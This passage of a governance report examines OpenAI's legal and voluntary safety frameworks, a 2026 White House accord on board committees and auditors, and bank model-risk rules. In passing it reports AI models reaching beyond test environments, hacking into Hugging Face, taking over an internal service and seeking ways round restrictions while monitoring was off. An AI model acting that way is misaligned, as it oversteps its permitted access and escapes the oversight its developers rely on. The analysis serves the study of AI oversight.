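OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and identifies several promises that it leaves out or weakens.

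The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level. It also makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. According to the critics, the newer document contains neither commitment. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluators to test models and safeguards, whereas the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers models it releases.

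The difference over internal use looks the most serious, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not all been released. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so the newer document must address it to comply. But the description can be short, and the law sets no minimum standard for the commitments it contains.

OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework still applies and goes further than the legal document. This answers any suggestion that the company has abandoned its voluntary promises, but it also confirms the critics' main complaint that the legal document is narrower.

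SB 53 gives companies a reason to write narrow frameworks. A developer that promises to have outsiders test every major model breaks its framework and may have to pay a penalty if it skips one test, while a developer that promises only that it may ask for outside input can skip every test without breaking its promise. Lawyers would naturally advise the weaker wording. A company might also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since researchers need to revise their methods more freely than a legal commitment allows. The critics' comparison does not show which reason mattered more to OpenAI.

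In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had violated California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, but the episode showed developers the risk of making firmer promises. The newer framework appeared three months later, though the timing does not prove that the dispute influenced it.

The voluntary framework may still have some legal force. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, California might have a case. But that case would be harder to win than if OpenAI had broken its legal framework, because the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

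A company with separate legal and voluntary frameworks could also break its stricter voluntary promises without the board knowing, if management reports only on legal compliance. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could prevent this by requiring management to report every departure from either framework and to explain any promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

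## The White House Accord: audits that report to a board committee

The laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require a developer's board to have a safety committee. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies promised President Trump that each of their boards would have one, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The signatories were chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

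The accord followed a run of safety incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) traced the idea for the accord to a conversation Meta's Zuckerberg had. He spoke with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it.

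### Four layers of checks

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) contains most of the one-page accord. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. Both report to an independent board committee, which ensures that the company deals with what they find.

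This arrangement is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added, and to what Commitment 8 of the EU Code recommends. Its main strength is that directors would hear from the people who run the controls, the people who check them and an outside auditor, as well as from executives. If an executive played down a problem, any of the others could still tell the directors about it.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. If they had taken their concern to an internal team that reported to directors, the executives' answer about the release schedule might not have been final.

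The internal team's role is unclear. The accord refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is meant to serve as internal audit. But the team must also ensure that the company fixes problems, and an auditor who oversees a fix will struggle to judge it impartially afterwards. The three lines model assigns auditing and overseeing fixes to different people. The reported text also does not require the team to be independent of the chief executive. OpenAI could conceivably give the work to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints.

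The audits are also narrow, because they check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its filter to block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and it does. The filter passes the audit, although one dangerous request in 100 gets through. Whether 99% is good enough depends on the company's risk tolerance, and the accord does not ask an auditor to judge that.

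### The December schedule

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published a schedule, which Stan (2026) sets out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
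| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

As of 6 December, none of these dates had passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on boards is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

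A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, so the auditor may begin without a standard to audit against. If the committee meets in January, the team, the auditor and the standards may all be new, and the committee could not learn much about whether the controls work. It could still usefully settle what the auditor will examine and make sure that the auditor's reports reach directors without passing through management.

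The White House also described the work differently in December, when it said the companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord asks the team and auditor to check the company's controls. A team that only tested models could fail to notice that someone had switched off the software meant to monitor them.

### What auditors should examine

Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need internal auditors. He thought auditors could find risk management practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate view of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to. He also warned that auditing costs money, slows people down, and depends on auditors being able and willing to find faults.

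A company that wants internal auditors has to decide what they will examine, who will employ them, how often they will audit and how much secret information they may see. In a 2025 paper on these choices, Gomez, Buick and colleagues distinguish audits of models, systems and governance.

An audit of the model examines what the trained model can do and tends to do, and whether the company's tests would reveal it. The system includes everything around the model, such as filters, access controls, monitoring software and the isolated environments where staff run tests. Governance covers how people make decisions, including who can approve a release and what happens after an alarming result.

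OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved failures at all three levels. An audit of the model might have found its tendency to look for ways around restrictions. An audit of the system should have caught that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests. Only an audit of governance would have examined how news of the agents' message board was supposed to reach the leaders who handled incidents.

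Auditing all three levels takes time, and few people are good at all three. A company that can do only one kind of audit might choose to audit the model, because AI researchers already know how to test models. But the cases of Boeing, BP and OpenAI suggest that auditing only the model would miss some of the most damaging failures, in which people inside the company knew about a danger and the directors did not.

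The accord calls for auditors to examine "controls, monitoring, and detection". That wording clearly covers the system and probably some testing of the model. A developer could reasonably claim to have complied without letting an auditor ask why executives ignored a warning or whether the safety team had enough staff.

### Who should do the auditing, and how often

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audits. A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two.

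Employees who audit their own company know how it works, can follow a project for months, and can see material that the company would hesitate to show an outsider. But they depend on the company for their pay and careers, and they may be friends with the people whose work they check. An outside firm has less reason to please the research team, though it may want the company to renew its contract. It takes longer to understand how the company works, however, and may not know what to ask for.

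A mixed arrangement seems the most practical for frontier developers, because many of the people who understand these models already work for the companies that build them. A permanent head of audit could report to the board and bring in specialists to attack a safeguard or check a biological test. The company would need to keep auditors from reviewing their own past work. If a researcher moves from the team that built a filter to the audit team, someone else should audit that filter.

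Choosing how often to audit involves a similar trade-off. If a control breaks at a random moment and an auditor checks it once a year, it will stay broken for about six months on average before the next check. With quarterly checks, the average falls to about six and a half weeks.

A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 12% chance of falling within the six weeks between OpenAI's first warning signs and the break-in, and a quarterly audit about a 46% chance. To catch the problem, the auditors would also have had to look at the hacking tests, and it is far from certain that they would have.

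More frequent audits would help, but audits triggered by events would probably help more. A developer could require one whenever a model takes control of a system it should not control, or whenever staff turn off monitoring for a test. Under that rule, the auditor would have arrived at OpenAI in early July, when agents took over an internal service. Constant auditing interrupts research, and auditors who attend every meeting may begin to feel responsible for decisions they are supposed to judge.

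Some auditing firms are already moving away from yearly audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### How much auditors may see

An auditor who sees only finished reports has to trust the people who wrote them. To check the reports, the auditor may need raw test results, records of what models did, details of security weaknesses and sometimes the model itself. All of these are valuable to competitors, and some would help an attacker. Giving more people access also increases the number of people someone could bribe or hack.

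A company can reduce this risk and still keep auditors informed. For example, the auditors could work on the company's own computers and take no copies. They could also examine a sample of the records rather than all of them.

Sampling can work well if the auditor chooses the sample. Suppose monitoring was off during 1% of a developer's tests. If an auditor picks 100 tests at random, the chance of finding at least one unmonitored test is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 tests it is about 95%. If management picks the tests, these figures don't apply, because management could easily find 300 monitored tests. An auditor who chooses a fairly small sample may therefore learn more than one who receives a large file someone else compiled.

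### METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

Two of the six signatories have already let external evaluators in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators*. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
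| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR, because Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| What the company can do first | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR's access at Anthropic looks broader. Someone who can move around a company much as an employee does may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention. BP's directors needed this kind of help, since the reports they received left out the most important warning signs. OpenAI's approach brings in more organisations with different skills, and one may notice what another missed. But each works within an agreed scope, and a problem that falls between two scopes may not be assigned to anyone.

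Anthropic's terms also appear to limit the company's control over publication more tightly than OpenAI's do. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could redact a great deal if it used its right to redact confidential information aggressively. OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication, though the assessor can presumably refuse. If an assessor finds a serious flaw a week before a release and agrees to wait a month, customers will get the model before the warning.

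Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, so OpenAI may treat its typical outside assessor better than Anthropic does.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison accurately describes their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can put real pressure on Anthropic by publishing an unwelcome report, but it cannot make Anthropic fix anything. Unless the agreement prevents it, Anthropic could also decline to renew METR's access.

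Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, other employees may be more cautious about answering assessors' questions.

The accord could make these evaluators more useful by having them report to a board committee as well as to the public. Companies redact reports to keep secrets from competitors and attackers, which is no reason to withhold them from their own directors. If the committee receives the full version, evaluators can tell directors about weaknesses too dangerous to publish.

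### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. Desai objects that the text does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore claim to have met the same commitment after audits of very different quality. The objection is sound, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them.

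Desai is concerned about familiar conflicts of interest. A firm might audit a safeguard it helped design. It might agree to examine only low-risk parts of a system, and customers might then take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole. Or the developer might dispute a finding and press the firm to narrow the audit's scope. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business with a developer before they start, explain their methods and submit their work to outside review. She also notes that specialists in testing models and specialists in auditing companies have different skills, so neither can safely assess everything alone.

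There is good evidence from pollution auditing that who pays an auditor makes a difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

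The result may not carry over fully to AI, where the problem is probably worse. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when nobody can prove the answer wrong.

American law has a partial solution for company accounts. At a listed company, the board's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the outside accountants, and those accountants may not sell the company certain other services. AI developers could copy this without waiting for a statute. If the accord's board committee chose the auditor, and only that committee could dismiss the auditor, the auditor would have less reason to fear the chief executive.

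Audits that report to a board committee would work best where the directors are independent. At Meta, Zuckerberg could keep the promise by appointing committee members with no job at the company or other tie to it, but they would still depend on his votes for their seats. The reported text does not define the "independent committee" it calls for.

### Who can stop a release

The reported text does not give anyone the power to stop a release. The committee must "ensure" that the company fixes the problems its auditors find, but the wording leaves open whether the fixes must come before release. The committee could argue that it cannot ensure this unless it can hold a model back. A chief executive could answer that the company will release the model now and fix the problem by the end of the month.

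This matters less at OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee already has the power under the company's agreement with Delaware to halt a release. OpenAI might well name this committee as the one it promised in the accord. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no comparable power under the company's scaling policy, and the accord would not require the company to change that.

The standards may also be weak. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the December schedule refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. A company that writes its own standard can choose one it already meets, and six rivals that have to agree on a shared standard may settle for what the least cautious of them will accept. A board committee that reviews compliance with a weak standard will usually find that the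 company has complied.

The accord's pledges are voluntary, and no penalty applies if a company breaks them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force has since obtained dates from the companies, so the government is at least following up, but the task force has no obvious way to punish a company that misses a deadline.

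The accord may have some indirect legal effect by creating evidence of what directors knew. If staff, internal auditors and an external evaluator had all reported a failing safeguard to the committee, its members could hardly claim ignorance, and a court might regard their inaction as bad faith. California's SB 53 could also apply if a company misled the public about its auditors' findings on catastrophic risk.

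Outsiders may never find out whether the committees work. The accord is supposed to give customers and the public confidence in AI, but the reports it describes go to the board. The reported text does not require a company to publish an audit, or even a summary of one.

### The case for the accord

The signatories mostly present the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei also called it "a start". Open's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if the companies and the president do this right, "we can win safely". Huang argued that safety does not conflict with innovation, because it is how a company earns trust.

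The administration was more enthusiastic. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

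Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. The companies went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, whereas a federal law might take years and could fix requirements in place before anyone knows how to audit these models well. A joint promise also eases competitive pressure, because an executive can more comfortably spend money on auditors if five other large companies have promised to do the same.

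Some companies would also have to make real changes to meet the accord. Many developers' frameworks scored zero for internal audit in 2025. Google's chief executive has now promised much the same board oversight of AI that Alphabet's shareholders voted down in 2024. Other companies will change less. Rugaber and colleagues note that signatories were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

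Critics doubt that promises are enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the same reporters that the hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. An accord about audits does little to end that race, since a company with excellent auditors can still feel that it must release a model before its rivals do.

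The accord's last part says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. That could encourage companies to comply, since they often keep voluntary promises to avoid regulation. But the threat is not very credible from Trump, who on the morning of the signing promised not to limit AI development and rejected calls for "guardrails". Congress, the states or a later administration could still act.

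### The companies that did not sign

The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it. Their reasons are unclear. They seem unlikely to oppose board oversight in principle, because both companies have signed the EU Code, which recommends a similar arrangement and is backed by a regulator. They may have disliked the wording, wanted more time or objected to something unrelated to boards.

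Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU Code, then drafted an American accord that also provides for internal checks, outside assessment and a board committee. This suggests that Meta did not object to board committees themselves. It may have objected to other parts of the Code, which is much longer, but its choices are at least consistent with a preference for promises that no regulator enforces.

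No European or Chinese developer signed either, nor did any smaller American one. Desai warns that audits designed for the largest companies could be too expensive for smaller firms, and wants requirements to match the risk. Smaller developers already had a complaint about a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the White House and the leading companies had agreed on in August. The government kept the framework's rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, so a small developer that wanted to follow the same practice as its larger rivals could not read the rules.

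## Banks: named executives and board oversight of models

Banks were using statistical models to approve loans long before chatbots existed, so their regulators have had years to work out who should answer for those models. American regulators wrote guidance on how banks should manage these models, while Britain made named executives answerable for parts of the business. Both approaches are now harder to apply because banks buy general-purpose AI from developers and cannot inspect it.

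### The 2011 guidance on model risk

In banking, a model is a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are incorrect or misused, as when people use a sound model for something it was not designed to do.

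Each bank was supposed to keep an inventory of models that were in use, being prepared for use or recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, any restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks. A frontier developer would need a wider inventory that included research prototypes, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Independent staff then validated each model by examining its assumptions and data and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance called for "effective challenge", which requires challengers to have an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them fixed. Staff who controlled model risk were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the competence, but it can only make recommendations.

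The board was ultimately responsible for managing model risk. It could delegate the work to senior management, which had to report regularly on significant risk from individual models and from all models together. Directors had to make sure the total risk stayed within their tolerance and order changes if it did not. The board or its delegates approved the bank's model policies and reviewed them every year, and internal audit reported its findings to the board.

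### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the regulators withdrew this guidance. The replacement, also titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge but never mentions a bank's board of directors. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. Most of what it describes is optional, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

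| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Models in general | Models other than generative AI and agents | Generative AI and agents |
| Role of the board | Ultimately responsible; keeps model risk within its tolerance | None stated | "May" set a risk appetite, name accountable executives and receive information |
| Force | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it | Sets no expectations for banks |

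American guidance on models is now less demanding of bank directors than it was in 2011, and its most specific advice on the newest systems is addressed to examiners. Directors still have duties under company law, and regulators can still act when poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. In 2014 the OCC also issued separate guidelines that set minimum standards for how the boards of certain large banks oversee risk.

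The regulators had some reason to loosen the rules. A small bank with a few simple models does not need a large bank's procedures, and the OCC had already had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate every model each year. The April text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The needs of small banks do not explain why it no longer mentions the boards of large ones.

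In April the regulators also promised to ask banks and others "in the near future" about the use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). As of 2 December, the request was not on the OCC's list of 2026 bulletins. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have received their own questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

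### Britain's named executives

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Each bank must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in the job.

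The regulator has to prove that a manager failed to act reasonably. Parliament originally passed a law that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but that provision never took effect. Sensible managers still record the questions they ask and the answers they receive, because it is hard to show that an unrecorded step was taken. The standard is stricter than Delaware's oversight duty because a manager can be liable for carelessness without bad faith.

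British regulators do not plan to write special rules for AI in finance. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists the existing rules that regulators think cover it, including the Bank of England's principles on model risk. Since 2024, those principles have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The board must approve the bank's approach to model risk, and the bank must give a senior manager overall responsibility for it.

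That manager's role does not relieve other managers of responsibility. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that an executive could avoid responsibility by pointing to the head of IT or risk, so whoever runs consumer lending would have to take reasonable steps to oversee the AI that approves loans. Some in the industry say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, thinks it is reasonable to expect managers to understand them, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

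The FCA's position is attractive for AI safety because it gives an executive a personal reason to find out how a system can fail. But it is hard to know how much understanding is enough. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers, as A&O Shearman reported in *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*.

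The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argued that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory duties. Senior managers therefore know they will be held responsible, but are less sure what would count as a good defence.

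### One loan model on its way to the board

Suppose a bank that still follows the 2011 guidance builds a model to estimate each personal loan applicant's chance of default, and rejects anyone above 6%. The guidance let each bank decide exactly which sign-offs to require, so this is one plausible version.

| Who | What they sign or record |
|---|---|
| Developers | The model's purpose, data, assumptions, test results and known limits |
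| Head of consumer lending, as the model's owner | A request to use the model, accepting responsibility for its use and performance |
| Validators with no part in building it | A report on its weaknesses and whether it suits the purpose |
| Risk-control staff | Approval, any limits on use, and an entry in the inventory |
| Internal auditors | A report to the board on whether the others did their jobs |
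| Senior management | A regular report to the board on significant model risk and compliance with policy |
| Directors | Approval of the policy, and a decision on whether total model risk is tolerable |

A bank's board decides how much model risk the bank may take and relies on others to report when a model exceeds its limits. The directors never approve individual models, such as one used for loans, because a large bank may have hundreds of them and a board that tried to approve each one would do it badly.

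A year later the validators check the results. The model predicted that 4% of 10,000 borrowers, or 400 people, would default, and 520 did. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number would usually fall between about 360 and 440. But a recession can push many people into default together, so the validators should allow a wider range, and how much wider is a matter of judgement.

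Suppose control staff conclude that the model is too optimistic and lower the cut-off from 6% to 4% until the developers repair the model. The head of consumer lending objects because the bank will turn away good customers, but cannot simply overrule the control staff. If each default costs $5,000, the 120 extra defaults have cost $600,000, which a large bank can easily absorb.

The board might see one line in a quarterly report about a fault in one model, but the more important question is whether other models share it. If 40 models use the same incorrect income data, errors that are small in each model could add up to a large problem. This is why the guidance asked for reports on total model risk. An AI developer's board could ask for similar reports on a safeguard that several of its models share.

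At a British bank, the head of consumer lending would probably be a senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers that area. If a faulty model led the bank to treat customers unlawfully, regulators would know to question that person first.

Control staff can let the bank use a model temporarily before validation is finished, which is a weak point in the process. The 2011 guidance suggested deadlines and limits on use in such cases. The 2026 text accepts early use for "an urgent business need" if the bank takes extra care. A frontier developer racing its rivals could claim an urgent business need before almost every release.

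### When the bank buys a model it cannot inspect

Suppose the bank replaces its own model with a general-purpose AI model from an outside developer. The new model reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends whether to lend. Nobody at the bank can sign the first row of the table, because nobody there built the model or knows what data went into it.

The 2011 guidance already addressed part of this problem. It advised banks to obtain test results and a clear account of a product's limits from the supplier, and to plan for losing access to the product. A bank that could not see the code could change the inputs and watch how the outputs changed, or compare the outputs with those of another model.

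For example, the validators could take 1,000 old applications and run each one twice, changing only the applicant's name. If the recommendation changes in 15 cases, they have found a serious problem without looking inside the model. But the same AI model may give different answers to an identical application, so they also need to run unchanged copies to see how often that happens. If the supplier updates the model, they have to repeat the test.

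The bank can also limit what the AI is allowed to do. The OCC (2026) advises examiners that a simple program with permission to make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The bank might let the AI make loan recommendations but require an employee to approve them.

Having a human review every decision is expensive if done properly. A bank that receives 2,000 applications a day and spends three minutes on each needs 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 full-time employees. Two people can do the job if they spend 20 seconds on each application, but they will mostly approve whatever the AI recommends. A board that is told only that "a human reviews every decision" cannot tell which kind of review the bank is doing.

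A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. Guidance that American regulators proposed in September would keep banks liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 16 December and would not be binding.

In 2023 the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over his oversight of a supplier. The supplier, a sister company, had built a new computer system for TSB, and many customers lost access to their accounts when the bank moved them to it in 2018. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly, partly because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was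 ready. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that its model is safe for lending could face a similar complaint.

However, Abarca could have demanded more evidence from a company in the same group. Most banks have far less influence over a frontier developer, and many may depend on the same few models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) says regulators are stepping up their work on AI partly because they fear for financial stability. The MPs' committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators supervise the services they provide to banks.

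A bank's directors can restrict a model's permissions or refuse to use it, but they cannot find out how it behaved during training or whether its developer ignored a warning. The developer's own board is much better placed to ask about both.

### Whether stronger risk functions meant less risk

In their 2013 study *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company's risk function on measures such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

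The main measure of danger was tail risk, a company's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, in which case its caution would explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. This comparison does not fully remove the effect of a change in attitude, because a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and sell the risky assets in the same year.

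A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not help. The same doubt about cause applies, but the finding fits the other cases in which bad news reached management but not the board.

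After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act provided a stronger test by requiring larger American bank holding companies to have a board risk committee, whether or not they wanted one. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a 2021 paper by René Stulz and three co-authors, found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average.

They think a committee is still useful because it helps a bank take the amount of risk it has chosen, which may be more or less than it was taking before. The White House Accord's committees may therefore not make AI safer just by existing. If directors accept a high risk of catastrophe, a competent committee may help the company take that risk.

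All of these studies also measure risk largely to the bank and its shareholders, not to outsiders.

### Whether personal accountability changed conduct

The best evidence that bankers behave differently when their own money is at risk comes from nineteenth-century New England, where they could be personally liable if their banks failed. New marriage laws then protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found that banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

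Comparing bankers by wedding date is a fairly good natural experiment, since few people choose the date with bank leverage in mind. But these bankers risked losing their homes and savings, while a modern executive more often risks a fine, a ban and a damaged career. Abarca's fine was small for a senior banker.

Evidence on the British regime is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which might mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

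An AI developer's board could copy the useful part of the regime without a new law by making one executive responsible for each major risk, including poor monitoring of internal tests, and writing down what that person must do. The directors and the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would then have known which executive was responsible for it.

### Two voluntary standards

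Companies outside banking often use voluntary standards instead. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Under the framework, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risks, but there is no separate list of duties for directors. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

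ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in the same year, is more formal. It requires "top management", the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, to set an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and review the system at planned intervals. The organisation must also carry out internal audits. At many companies, executives could perform all of top management's duties without the board.

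An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not show that any particular model is safe. Neither standard gives directors as much responsibility as American banking guidance did in 2011.

### How many boards oversee AI

Company filings are better than surveys for counting the boards that oversee AI, because surveyed directors may describe what they think they should be doing. EY's Center for Board Matters examined the 2025 filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies and found that 40% had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% in 2024. The share that mentioned AI as part of the board's oversight of risk rose from 16% to 48%.

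These are very large companies, and smaller ones probably lag behind. A wider count by ISS-Corporate, a corporate governance adviser, found that about 31% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some form of board oversight of AI in 2024. The two figures use different definitions, so they do not show a trend.

The increase is large, but some of it may reflect changes in what companies disclose. A board that has discussed AI for years might mention it only when investors start to ask. A company can also add AI to its audit committee's charter without giving the committee any more time, and EY would count that committee the same as one that meets the head of model risk every month.

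## A model release worked through: what directors should see and decide

A committee charter that mentions AI does not show what directors would do when a release is due, so this section works through an example. Larkmoor, an invented developer, wants to release an agent for jobs such as paying invoices and changing software. All figures for Larkmoor are made up.

### From the researchers' estimate to the auditors' correction

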